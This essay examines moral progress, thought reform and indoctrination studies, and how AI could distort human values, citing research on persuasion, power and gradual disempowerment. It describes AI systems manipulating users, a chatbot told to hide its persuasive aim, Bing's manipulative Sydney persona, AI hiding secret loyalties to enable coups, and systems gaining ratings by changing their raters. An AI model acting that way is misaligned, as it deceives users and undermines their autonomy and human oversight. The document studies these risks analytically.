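Abolition may look like progress only because we share the abolitionists' values. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, suggests judging moral change by its process instead of its result. If people changed their norms because they reduced a bias or tried a new way of living together and learned from it, we have some reason to think the new norms are better. She compares such processes to double-blind drug trials, which make a conclusion more trustworthy without guaranteeing that it is true.

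Anderson is most concerned about the bias of powerful people who assume that everyone accepts the rules that benefit them. Argument alone rarely corrects this bias, she says, because the powerful can keep debating indefinitely while nothing changes. Her remedy is *contention*, in which people who object to a rule refuse to follow it, protest, and disrupt ordinary life until others have to take notice. On this account, every slave who escaped from a plantation contributed to moral inquiry by declaring that they did not accept the system.

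That step depends on her contractualism, the view that right and wrong consist in principles that everyone could will together. If she is right, mass refusal is direct evidence that a rule is wrong. People who reject contractualism can still accept it as indirect evidence, because it shows that the people under the rule are suffering and that its defenders have the facts wrong.

Contention continued after emancipation, as freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States disputed the terms of the free labour systems tried there. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) concludes that they won more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them on the basis of abstract moral arguments.

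The history does not always fit this account. Animal Charity Evaluators, an advocacy group that has studied abolition for lessons about animals, reports a consensus among historians that the threat of slave uprisings played no major role in ending the British slave trade in 1807. Opponents of abolition mentioned the threat far more often than supporters did. The group credits enslaved people with a larger role in other events, including the founding of Haiti and the change in British attitudes after the Demerara uprising of the 1820s. Animals are a harder case for Anderson, since they can't organise. Buchanan and Powell point out that the pressure to treat them better has come entirely from people. Protest by the wronged may be the best way to expose some biases, but it may not be necessary for all moral progress.

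Organised movements can also spread errors. Anderson accepts that social movements are not inherently progressive, and suggests asking whether a movement speaks truth to power. The eugenics movement did badly on that test, because its members were often powerful and its targets were mostly poor or locked up. Buck's lawyer had been a director of the institution that wanted to sterilise her, and he called no witnesses, so the courts did not hear her side.

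### Conditions for moral progress

Buchanan and Powell compare human morality to a species of water flea that grows defensive spines and a helmet only if it detects predators in the water where it develops. The armour protects the flea but slows it down. They argue that people who grow up with signs of threat from outsiders, such as disease, violence or competition for scarce food, tend to develop a morality that favours their own group. Where such threats are rare and people can gain from cooperation, they can extend more moral concern to outsiders.

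They call inclusive morality a "luxury good", because it is likely to be widespread and stable only where people are fairly safe and prosperous. It can shrink if threats return, or if people believe they have. They cite experiments in which one person offers to split money with a stranger, and both get nothing if the stranger refuses. People from societies with developed markets tended to offer fairer splits than people from societies without them. Britain in the age of abolition was richer and safer than it had ever been, and it had high literacy, free expression and a government that responded to public opinion.

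These conditions make progress possible but do not guarantee it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard notes in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that Buchanan and Powell deny any uniform tendency towards progress. Britain was prosperous while it was a leading slave-trading nation, and the United States was rich, literate and fairly free when its states were sterilising people. Buchanan and Powell's theory can explain the sterilisations, because it includes the possibility that influential people spread false beliefs about a threat, and eugenicists warned that the unfit would outbreed everyone else. But the theory would be more convincing if researchers could measure such beliefs in advance and predict which societies will turn on their own members.

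### Hindsight and repair

Slavery and sterilisation are poor evidence of how often near-unanimous moral views are wrong, because we pick such examples after deciding that they were errors. A fair count would start with every moral view that nearly everyone held in 1750, for example, including the views that murder is wrong and that parents should feed their children. Most of those views might still seem right. We also can't count the errors that people still share, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the famous cases suggest.

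Part of the argument from these cases does not assume that we judge better than our ancestors did. Most people once believed that slavery was permissible, and *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (Anderson, 2013) finds a nearly worldwide consensus today that it violates a right. If the question has one right answer, one of these large majorities must be wrong. We have better reason than our own confidence to think the earlier one was wrong, since its defenders relied on factual claims that turned out to be false.

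People eventually found and corrected these errors, which suggests that human morality can repair itself. But slavery had existed for thousands of years before it was abolished. The House of Commons voted to end the slave trade in 1807, "after the best part of 30 years" (Walvin, 2007, *The Emancipation Movement in Britain*). Parliament passed an act to abolish slavery in most of the empire in 1833, and the United States abolished it in 1865 after a civil war. Brown told 80,000 Hours that there had been no lasting or successful moral campaign against slavery anywhere until the British one, and he infers that abolition was not inevitable. One success in so long a period is a small sample, but it gives little reason to expect that somebody will always correct a shared error in time.

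Sterilisation took less time to discredit. Advances in genetics weakened the case for it, and the Nazis' use of it badly damaged the reputation of eugenics. These changes came too late for Buck, who could no longer have children. Some American states went on sterilising people into the 1970s, more than sixty years after the first law. The Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law on sterilising criminals in 1942, but it has never formally overruled *Buck v. Bell*.

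To correct a moral error, people must also remain able to act on what they learn. In 1861, hoping to prevent a civil war, Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery. According to Williams, it would also have changed the amendment process to prevent any later amendment on the matter. It never took effect because too few states ratified it.

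## How far can indoctrination change what a person values?

After it took power in 1949, the Chinese Communist Party tried to change the values of a whole country through programmes of *thought reform* in universities, offices, peasant organisations and prisons. The American journalist Edward Hunter called this "brainwashing", a translation of a Chinese colloquialism. The original studies describe a process that was slower and less reliable than the irresistible mind control many people took the word to mean. Even so, it could make an innocent man believe, at moments, that he was a spy.

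The best-known of these studies is the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), which reports interviews with 25 Westerners who had been through the programme in prison and 15 Chinese intellectuals who had been through it in universities or "revolutionary colleges". Lifton met them in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955, and typically spent fifteen to twenty hours with each Westerner, starting within days of the person's release. He describes thought reform as a combination of confession, in which people renounced their past, and re-education in Communist doctrine. In his account, the officials in charge used both force and moral appeal, and regarded the process as a cure. His Chinese interviewees had left the mainland, often because they had reacted badly to the programme, so his sample probably leaves out many of the people on whom it worked best.

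### One prisoner's conversion

The psychologist Edgar Schein had interviewed American prisoners returning from the Korean War. In *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), he and two colleagues divided indoctrination into three stages. The first, *unfreezing*, weakens whatever supports a person's present beliefs, such as friends who share them. In the second, *changing*, the person takes on new beliefs, often from people nearby who already hold them. The third, *refreezing*, fits the new beliefs into the person's habits and relationships, so that they can last without constant pressure. The case of a French doctor whom Lifton calls Charles Vincent shows all three stages and how refreezing can fail.

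Vincent had practised medicine in China for twenty years when five men with revolvers arrested him on a street in Shanghai. They put him in a small cell with eight Chinese prisoners, who could earn credit towards their own release by reforming him. His cellmates sat around him and shouted that he was an imperialist and a spy. An interrogator told him that the government never arrested an innocent man. When he denied any crime, the guards chained his ankles and handcuffed his wrists behind his back, so that he had to eat like a dog. They kept him awake for eight days and nights. He invented an American spy ring to satisfy them, but the judge rejected the story when Vincent could not supply details. Eventually he agreed to whatever the judge suggested. He told Lifton that by then he could not remember what he had said two minutes earlier.

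About two months after Vincent's arrest, the guards removed his chains, let him sleep for eight hours a night and spoke to him kindly. He soon joined the cell's study group, which met for ten to sixteen hours a day. One prisoner read a Communist text aloud, and then each gave an opinion and criticised the others'. Vincent had to judge everything from "the people's standpoint", which treated news and intelligence as the same thing. He had once told an American journalist that he had seen the Communist army's horse-drawn artillery, so by this standard he had been a spy. Likewise, a prisoner who dropped a plate was wasting the people's money. At first Vincent only repeated the correct phrases, but over weeks and months he began to accept them and apply them to himself.

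By his third year he had become skilled at reforming other prisoners. The officials moved him to a better wing and let him teach French and medicine. He expected a sentence of twenty years or more and thought the government generous. It sentenced him to three years, which he had already served, and expelled him.

Vincent's new beliefs did not last long in Hong Kong. One evening he admitted his crimes to a retired merchant who struck him as a kind of judge. The next morning he wrote to his wife that it had been cruel to make a criminal out of someone like him. He had learned in prison that his own country was making no progress, but he saw a modern steamer from there in the harbour. By his last interviews with Lifton, he was convinced that the Communists had wronged him.

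Vincent described what he had felt in prison as "a special kind of belief". He had not been fully convinced, but he had accepted the doctrine because every disagreement brought trouble. He had come to feel guilty by the new standard, so he was not just pretending. But the belief faded once he left the people who enforced it, so his lasting principles had not changed. Others may have changed more deeply. Lifton revisited many of his Western subjects three or four years later, and his account of those visits includes a chapter on a Jesuit whom he calls converted.

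### Lifton's eight themes

From cases like these, Lifton drew eight features of what he called *ideological totalism*, in which a movement claims authority over everything its members think:

- *Milieu control*: the movement controls what people read, hear and say, and tries to control what they tell themselves.
- *Mystical manipulation*: leaders provoke feelings and actions that are meant to look spontaneous, and justify this by a higher purpose.
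- *The demand for purity*: everything is either good or evil, and since nobody can be pure enough, everyone feels guilty.
- *The cult of confession*: people must keep confessing, even to things they never did, because the movement claims to own their private thoughts.
- *The "sacred science"*: members may not question the doctrine, which is supposed to be both holy and scientifically proven.
- *Loading the language*: stock phrases cut thinking short. In thought reform, "bourgeois mentality" was enough to dismiss a wish to hear the other side.
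- *Doctrine over person*: when someone's experience conflicts with the doctrine, she has to reinterpret the experience, as Vincent did with his old conversations.
- *The dispensing of existence*: the movement decides who has a right to exist, and its members fear losing that right.

Lifton offered the themes as a test for any environment, but he warned against superficial comparisons. He wrote that no environment is completely totalist and that many fairly moderate ones show some of the signs.

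### What the prisoners of war did and did not believe

Chinese officials used a milder version of thought reform on American prisoners during the Korean War. More than 4,000 survived, and 21 of them, about one in two hundred, refused to go home when the war ended. Some of the 21 may have stayed because they feared punishment for collaborating. But a man could come to admire communism and still want to see his family, so probably more than 21 changed their views.

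According to The Military Psychologist (2023), Schein and others conducted nearly 4,000 psychological assessments of returning prisoners. Global Dashboard's *Coercive persuasion* (2007) quotes Schein as saying that only a few men avoided collaborating altogether, and that most did things that seemed trivial to them. A prisoner might admit that America had faults, then write and sign a list of them, then share it with a discussion group or on the radio.

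Yet most of this collaboration involved no change of ideology. *Coercive Persuasion* concludes that the indoctrination was not very effective, but that Chinese control over the prisoners' social life was effective. The psychologist Albert Biderman similarly thought that the Americans who confessed to waging germ warfare had told their interrogators whatever would make the torture stop, according to Bryn Mawr College's *Albert Biderman*. Signed confessions are therefore poor evidence about values. The low number of converts is not conclusive either, since the prisoners went through a weaker programme than Vincent did.

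### The dispute over "brainwashing"

In the 1970s and 1980s the debate turned to new religious movements, especially the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies. The psychologist Margaret Singer and others argued that such groups used coordinated psychological and social pressure to control their recruits. Some families hired "deprogrammers" to argue their children out of a group. Lifton learned that deprogrammers were using his eight themes, and that cult leaders were also studying them, supposedly to keep the practices they described out of their own groups.

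The sociologist Eileen Barker counted how many people the methods worked on. Her 1978 and 1979 surveys, catalogued by British Religion in Numbers, covered 224 British members of the church, 217 people who attended its London-area workshops, and 1,621 applicants. The Spectator's 1984 review of her book reported that the church never left its guests alone and showered them with flattery. Even so, only 10% of those who went to a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and only 4% were full-time members two years later. In *Psychological induction into the large-group*, a psychiatric study of the church's 21-day workshops, 71% of participants left after the first two days and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who dropped out later in the course.

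Critics of the church thought 4% was remarkably high for one weekend. They pointed out that only about 1% of the audience came forward at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, and that those people then went back to their jobs and families. The comparison is rough, because people who agree to spend a weekend with a small sect have already shown unusual interest. A stronger objection to Barker's argument is that the dropouts left before the group could do much to them. Her figures are evidence against the idea that a workshop can convert almost anyone, but we can learn little from them about how years of membership affect the few who stay.

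Defenders of the brainwashing theory relied on former members who said their group had controlled their minds. Sceptics answered that many of these witnesses had been through deprogramming, which gave them a reason to describe their past that way. The American Psychological Association had asked a task force under Singer to examine the question, but in 1987 it declined to endorse the task force's report, which it said lacked scientific rigour. The association added that it did not have enough information to take a position. Barker (2011) complains in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* that the movements, their opponents and the media all presented selective images of the groups.

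The two sides' best evidence is compatible. Most people who are free to leave do, especially if they have friends elsewhere, but those who can't leave, or have few ties outside, may change a good deal, at least while the pressure lasts.

### Schools and whole populations

Thought reform tried to replace the values of adults, but schools can reach people before their values have settled. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to compare Germans who grew up under the Nazis with those born earlier or later. They counted respondents as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions about whether Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly to blame for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims.

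Of the people born outside the 1930s, 3.6% were committed antisemites. People born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed antisemites, after adjustment for education and other differences. The gap is 3.9 points when everyone born since 1950 is excluded. The oldest of the 1930s group were fifteen when the Nazi regime fell, so their attitudes had lasted for half a century, even though German schools and law rejected antisemitism during that time. This is much better evidence of lasting change than a prisoner's confession. However, some nine in ten of the group did not meet the study's strict definition of a committed antisemite.

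The same children also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation, and comparing birth years can't separate those experiences from their schooling. Comparing towns gives another clue. In towns where antisemitic parties had won no votes or fielded no candidates between 1890 and 1912, being born in the 1930s raised the share of committed antisemites by about 4 percentage points. Where those parties had averaged a tenth of the vote, Voigtländer and Voth's estimates imply a rise of about 8 points. Indoctrination seems to have worked best on children whose neighbours already held some of the prejudice.

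Voigtländer and Voth found no larger effect in places with more radios, cinema seats or Nazi party members per person. They infer that schools and youth organisations caused most of the effect. That is plausible, but those institutions were everywhere in Germany, so there was no region without them for comparison.

China's reform of its school politics course allowed a cleaner test, because the government introduced the new textbooks in different provinces in different years between 2004 and 2010. It openly intended the textbooks to shape students' beliefs. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students who had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. Some had used the old textbooks, while others from the same province, perhaps only a year younger, had used the new ones.

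The researchers used a method called *difference in differences*. Suppose average trust in officials rises by 0.3 points from one year group to the next in a province that changed its books, and by 0.1 points in a province that did not. The researchers would attribute the remaining 0.2 points to the change of books, assuming that trust would otherwise have risen equally in both provinces.

Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. The shifts were about 10% to 20% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of this size would move a student from the middle of the group that had used the old books to between its 54th and 58th percentiles. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, which suggests the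 effect came from the content of the books.

The government did not get everything it wanted. National identity and attitudes to ethnic minorities did not change significantly, and support for protecting the environment moved slightly in the wrong direction. Students who had used the new books were less likely to have invested in stocks or bonds, but were about as politically active as those who had not.

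Only 18.6% of invited students took part, though the rate was nearly the same for both sets of books. Some may have given politically safe answers, but the survey was private and many rated officials poorly. A bigger limitation is that trust in officials is largely a belief about how they behave, which a person could revise without changing any value. The students had also left school only one to four years earlier. The German study is better evidence about lasting values, though the Chinese study is better evidence about what caused the change.

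### Which of these conditions do AI systems meet?

An ordinary chatbot shares some features with these programmes but lacks the ones that made Vincent's prison so powerful.

| Feature | In Vincent's prison | In today's AI systems | How AI could gain more of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of surroundings | Officials controlled nearly everything he read and heard | Mostly absent, since users can look elsewhere | A state permits only one system, or people get nearly all their information through it |
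| Isolation | No friends or allies | AI can't impose it, though some users may withdraw by themselves | Companionship that users find easier than friendship |
| Group pressure | Eight cellmates against one | Absent from a private chat | Many AI accounts that pose as people and agree with one another |
| Confession | Forced, repeated and recorded | Partly present, since users volunteer private thoughts and some systems store them | Employers or officials gain access to the records |
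| Personal tailoring | Cellmates worked on his particular "thought problems" | Present | Longer memory of each user |
| Constant availability | Up to sixteen hours of study a day | Present, but the user decides when to stop | Devices that listen and speak all day |
| Scale | Several people to reform one | Present, since one system can talk to millions | Use in every school and office |

The most important difference between a commercial chatbot and Lifton's and Schein's prison cases is that the chatbot's users are not confined. Someone who dislikes what a chatbot tells her can close the window, just as most of Barker's workshop guests went home. A government could use an AI interrogator in a prison, but much of the effect would still come from the chains and lack of sleep. The prison cases are therefore weak evidence that a commercial chatbot could fundamentally change what an unwilling adult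 values.

Some of the captors' techniques can be used without confining anyone. The prisoners of war moved from a small admission to a signed list and then to a public statement. A person who discusses her views with an AI system also puts them in writing, often one small concession at a time. In the Swedish clipboard trick, people readily defended positions they thought they had endorsed. But the prisoners' statements seldom changed their ideology, and typed concessions may do no more.

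Schools are a closer comparison to AI influence than prisons are. The Chinese students could find other views online, and the textbooks still moved their opinions a little. An AI tutor used throughout a country would also reach young people for years and be presented as teaching them facts. Small average shifts can matter at that scale. If opinions on some question follow a bell curve, and the top 10% count as extreme, then moving everyone toward that end by 15% of a standard deviation raises the extreme share to about 13%. In a population of 100 million, that is about three million more people. Experiments on AI persuasion can test whether AI systems produce shifts of that size.

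The German results suggest that an AI system's influence would also depend on what people already believe. The Nazi curriculum was much the same everywhere, but it had its greatest effect where it matched local prejudice. An AI system can adjust its message to each user, so it might appeal to prejudices that a uniform curriculum would have missed. But the findings on radio and cinema suggest that exposure does not always lead to influence, so heavy use of AI systems would not by itself show that they had changed anyone's values.

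AI could differ most from thought reform at the refreezing stage. Vincent's new beliefs weakened when he lost the group that supported them and began to see things that contradicted them. An AI adviser can stay with a person through changes of job, city and friends, and keep supporting a view that would otherwise fade. It could also supply the kind of contrary evidence that Vincent's captors kept from him. Which it does will depend partly on how its developers build it and partly on whether its users keep consulting friends and other sources that can show them when it is wrong.

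## How could AI distort people's values, even when it is trying to help?

Vincent's captors set out to change him, but an AI system could change someone's values without anybody intending it, while doing what she asks. Dai described four ways this could happen. AI could put people in situations that their values don't fit, offer them things that part of them can't resist, find their blind spots while searching for what they like best, or give them arguments that are persuasive but wrong. He granted that new technology would cause some of these problems anyway, but he worries that AI will speed up invention more than it speeds up people's understanding of how to handle the inventions.

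### New powers and stronger temptations

Suppose a widower uses a chatbot that imitates his late wife, built from her old messages. He has promised it a visit every evening, and then he meets somebody new. He formed his idea of faithfulness before chatbots could imitate the dead, and he now feels both that he should keep his promises to her and that nobody can make a promise to a program. He may follow whichever feeling is stronger on the night he decides and later defend the choice as a principle, much as people in the Swedish clipboard trick defended answers they had never given.

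One such case does little harm. But Dai thinks AI could give people so much power, so quickly, that their values would yield more or less random answers to many important questions at once. Chatbots like the widower's already exist, but many such novelties arriving at once would require AI that can do much of the work of scientists and engineers.

Dai compares the irresistible options to stronger versions of video game and social media addiction. Companionship is a likely example. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that most people can't get limitless affection, patience and understanding from other humans, but developers can build AI systems that supply them. Suppose a man values his friends but finds an AI companion easier after a long day at work. If he regrets each evening he spends with it, he has a self-control problem, but his values are intact.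 His values change if his friends later drift away and he decides that friendship was never worth the trouble. This can happen with today's companions, though nobody knows how much stronger the attraction could become.

### Searching for what people like best

Dai's third route begins with an AI sensibly trying to find out what a person wants. Suppose an AI planner invents possible retirements for a woman, predicts how she would rate each one, and recommends the plan with the highest rating. Each rating combines the plan's true quality, meaning what she would think of it after careful reflection, with some error. Picking the highest rating favours good plans, but it also favours plans whose ratings are inflated by large errors.

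To see how this can go wrong, suppose that quality and error are independent and each follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one point. Suppose also that one plan in a thousand happens to hit a blind spot, such as a weakness for flattery, which adds ten points to its rating without making it any better. The table shows the average true quality of the winning plan.

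| Plans compared | Without the blind spot | With the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

Without the blind spot, a longer search always finds a better plan, though the plan is never as good as its rating. With the blind spot, a search through 100 plans usually misses the flattering ones, but a search through 1,000 has a 63% chance of finding at least one, which is then almost always chosen. If the flattering plans were harmful instead of average, a long search could leave her worse off than picking a plan at random. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a more thorough search can do more damage, even if the planner has no harmful goal.

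The planner could also distort her values. If it treats her ratings as the measure of her values, it will conclude that she values flattery above almost everything else, and after some years of living the life it chose for her, she may come to value flattery that much. Formal models of AI incentives describe a related danger, in which a system gets better ratings by changing the person who gives them.

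One researcher replied to Dai that people can reason explicitly, so they should be able to notice when something is wrong. Human reasoning has also worked well in conditions very different from those in which it evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to ones they handle correctly. Dai agreed that gut feeling and reasoning can check each other, but noted that both can err in the same direction and that one can be strong enough to override the other. He thought this check often protects people from human manipulators but would probably fail against a much more powerful search, though no one has tested this for moral judgement.

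Many companies already do a narrow form of this search when they compare versions of a page or video and keep whichever holds people's attention best. A search over whole ways of life would need AI that can predict people's reactions to things they have never experienced.

### Persuasive arguments that are wrong

The teacher's argument about consent had one flaw that a single counterexample could expose. A longer argument can mislead people even if each step looks reasonable. Suppose a nurse asks an AI system for a detailed argument about whether she may lie to dying patients, and it gives her one with twenty steps. If each step has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all twenty are true is only about 36%. She checks the steps one at a time, finds each convincing, and becomes as confident in the conclusion as she was in each step. The system has misled her, even though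 it did not lie and gave her the argument she asked for.

Today's chatbots can write arguments like this. Experiments can test how much they change people's moral views. More capable systems might find arguments whose flaws even specialists would miss.

It is hard to design an AI system that avoids all four routes. The system will sometimes have to ask its user about a choice that depends on her values. But the wording of the question may influence her answer, just as the philosophers' choices about a deadly disease depended on whether they read about people being saved or dying. Dai saw a dilemma here, since a very cautious system might be paralysed or restrict itself to options that look safe but are much worse than the best ones, while a less cautious system might corrupt her values despite trying hard not to.

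### When the AI works for somebody else

Dai also expects people to use AI to change other people's values on purpose. Someone who benefits from a change in your values has a reason to cause it, even if you lose more than they gain.

Suppose a lender wants people to stop thinking of thrift as a virtue. Its AI system talks to a million customers, tries different approaches, and checks a month later which customers have borrowed. The lender can train the system to repeat whatever worked, and neither the lender nor the system has to understand why it worked.

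A system that protects customers from manipulation has no such simple measure. Suppose two messages each persuade one customer in twenty to borrow. One correctly shows that a loan for a training course would pay for itself, and the other makes careful savers feel pathetic. Since both are equally persuasive, the defender has to judge whether each gives people a good reason to borrow. Dai argued that it is easier to train AI to manipulate people than to defend them, because it is unclear how to separate manipulation from useful information. A customer could block all outside messages, including those from friends who might be repeating what an AI told them, but this would badly damage her moral development.

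The asymmetry is probably real, but smaller than it first appears. The lender can easily measure borrowing, but it would have to follow people for years to learn whether they had given up thrift as a principle, though it may not care so long as they borrow. Defenders can catch many manipulators without a general theory of manipulation, by checking factual claims and revealing who paid for a message. They would do worst against messages that contain no false statement and come from an honest source. Advertisers can already run a crude version of this attack, but reliably getting past the target's own AI defences would require a more capable system.

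The contest also favours people who are certain of simple values. Dai gives the example of a man who cares only about the glory of his god. He can tell his AI to block any message that might change his values, and by his own standards he loses nothing. A woman who suspects that some of her moral views are wrong can't do this without also blocking the arguments that could correct her. She needs a filter that separates good arguments from manipulation, which nobody knows how to build. The believer's AI also has an easier job when it tries to change other people's values, because it can check whether they have joined his faith. The woman wants people to think well, which is harder to measure.

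Small advantages can add up if people change sides in only one direction. If 2% of uncertain people convert each year and nobody converts back, half will have converted after about 34 years. But people do leave closed movements, and Vincent's new beliefs weakened within weeks. A believer who blocks unwelcome messages may also miss facts he needs, and so make bad decisions. An uncertain person can still be firm about how she forms her values, for example by refusing to discuss them with anonymous accounts.

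Uncertain people could also start manipulating others. Dai admitted he might be willing to manipulate someone whose values were very likely wrong, especially if that person was trying to do the same to him. If many people reasoned this way, each side's manipulation would give the other a justification for its own.

### Does power corrupt moral judgement?

AI could also change people's values by giving them power. A manager with a thousand AI workers can give orders all day and never hear a complaint. Psychologists have only recently begun to study that situation, but they have studied power over people for decades.

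In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis made 28 business students supervisors in a simulated workplace. Half could transfer their workers and raise or cut their pay, and the other half had no such powers. According to *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013), the powerful supervisors relied on persuasion in only 16% of their 198 attempts to influence workers, while the others relied on it every time. This comparison means little, because the others had no alternative to persuasion.

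The powerful supervisors gave their workers lower ratings than the other supervisors did, and only 35% of them wanted to meet their worker for a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79% of the others. Supervisors without power were almost three times as likely to think the workers' effort came from the workers' own motivation.

MacLellan searched for a published replication and asked specialists in the field, but found none. His own pilot study had seven students, who threatened punishment in only two of 28 attempts to influence workers. He suggested that management norms had changed since 1972. But all four students with power offered their workers raises, and Kipnis had counted raises as a use of power. He found no clear difference in how the two groups rated their workers, though seven students are too few to settle whether Kipnis was right.

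*Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010) reported that powerful people condemned other people's cheating more than powerless people did, but also cheated more themselves. When the power was illegitimate, the pattern reversed and the powerful judged themselves more strictly than they judged others. An investigation later found that Stapel had fabricated data in other papers. According to a notice from Psychological Science, which published the study, the investigators cleared this paper after finding no evidence of fraud. That makes the data more credible, but it doesn't show that the result would replicate.

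Another of Stapel's papers, written with Lammers and Stoker, reported that power over other people and freedom from their influence had opposite effects on stereotyping. *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”* repeated one of its experiments with 295 people instead of 113. People with power over others still stereotyped less than people with freedom from influence, but the effects were much smaller, and neither group differed significantly from a control group.

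Some reported effects of power are not obviously corruption. In 2009, Lammers and Stapel found that people who felt powerful relied more on rules and less on consequences. Whether that is a moral improvement depends on the rules. A later team found the same pattern, including in an exact repeat of one experiment with 99 people, but only in dilemmas where nobody's life was at stake.

Reviews that pool many studies also have mixed results. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants. They found that briefly making people feel powerful had no significant overall effect on how much they helped others. Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples from 95 articles and found that power was associated with more unethical behaviour, while status, roughly the respect a person receives from others, was associated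 with less.

Both findings could be right, since power might make people cheat more without making them less generous. Power may also be linked to unethical behaviour partly because unscrupulous people are better at gaining it. Pretending to be a supervisor for an hour can change how someone acts, but that change is weak evidence about lasting values. Following people for years before and after they gained real power would give better evidence.

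The kind of power may matter as well. In *Power corrupts, but control doesn't*, Cislak and colleagues (2018) distinguish power over other people from control over one's own life. If they are right that only the first corrupts, an AI system that helps someone manage her own affairs should do her little harm, while one that lets her direct thousands of people is more dangerous. AI can already give people both kinds of power to some degree.

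### Rulers who need nobody

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even dictators today need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. It argues that AI could remove the need for such people, and with it one of the main checks on a ruler's power.

According to a summary by Forethought, which published the report, the people most likely to plot a coup using AI are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. They might make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, or hide secret loyalties in AI systems that other people rely on. They might also deny everyone else access to the AI capabilities most useful for a coup. The report concludes that such a coup could happen even in established democracies.

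People who refuse a ruler's orders inform him as well as limit him. In Anderson's account of moral progress, powerful people often learn that a rule is wrong only when others stop obeying it. A soldier who won't fire on a crowd shows his commander that the order is monstrous, and may also stop the shooting. If loyal machines replaced the soldiers, the ruler could keep acting on his errors without hearing any objection he had to take seriously. He could also use AI to spread his values by controlling what everyone else reads and hears.

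The report assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. Ruling entirely without soldiers would also require machines that can do soldiers' physical work. The argument is weaker if rival institutions have equally capable AI, or if developers build systems that refuse illegal orders and that nobody can secretly alter to obey them. The plotters would then still need other people's cooperation.

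### Slow change through the economy and culture

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over their society without a coup or any other plot. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because both need people. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. If AI replaced most workers, people would lose their wages and much of their influence over what companies produce. Governments have extended education and political rights partly because they needed capable workers, soldiers and taxpayers. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

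This argument applies to values most directly through culture. Until now, ideas have needed people to repeat them, so an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. This protection has never been reliable, but it has limited how harmful a lasting idea could be. AI systems that write, recommend and learn from one another's output could keep an idea circulating even if it benefited nobody. They could also try variations of conspiracy theories or moral doctrines much faster than people can, leaving societies less time to learn to resist the harmful ones.

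Kulveit and colleagues give a small example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, where they became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. But Sydney spread partly because people found it fascinating, so the case doesn't show that a cultural pattern can survive without human interest.

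Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could make the ideas that spread less likely to be ones that benefit people. They acknowledge that culture has always shaped what people want, so they can't object to AI merely because it changes people's values. Today's systems already influence culture to some extent, but the full economic argument depends on AI that can do nearly all human work better and more cheaply.

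The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account models only the forces that make the problem worse and leaves out people who notice what is happening and fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. He adds that countries differ. The European Union's labour protections may soften job losses, while China's government may restrict how companies use AI. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform or permanent as Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

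This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of a smooth decline, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and that competitors would displace anyone who held back. If so, a cautious country would protect its people's influence only as long as it could keep up with less cautious ones. Jedlička also concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he expects that conflict over AI could itself be highly disruptive.

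The strength of Jedlička's objection also depends on timing. The screenwriters could pressure the studios because the studios needed scripts. Workers and citizens still have this kind of leverage, so the objection is strongest while AI is replacing only some of them. It is much weaker for the later stage, when a strike would cost an employer almost nothing.

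## How much do today's AI systems change people's moral views?

Experiments have shown that a short conversation with an AI system can change how people rate a moral case and what they think about a policy. It is harder to find out whether it changes their values. Suppose a researcher asks the teacher how wrong it is for grown children to refuse their parents help, and her answer falls from 7 to 5 on a nine-point scale. Her rating has changed, but this might only reflect her mood. Her opinion changes if she comes to believe that she owes her own mother nothing. Her values change if she stops thinking that family ties create duties at all, including her children's duties to her. Her conduct changes when she stops the payments. Each of these changes can happen without the others. Experiments have also shown that AI can change conduct in small ways, but none has yet shown a lasting change in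 anyone's values.

### Changed ratings

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 people at the University of Hong Kong (average age 23). Participants rated eight cases of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four cases, the chatbot discussed the behaviour and tried to change the rating, and it was instructed to hide that aim. For the other four, a neutral chatbot chatted about things like cats and dogs. Participants then rated the case again, and 47 of them gave a third rating about two weeks later.

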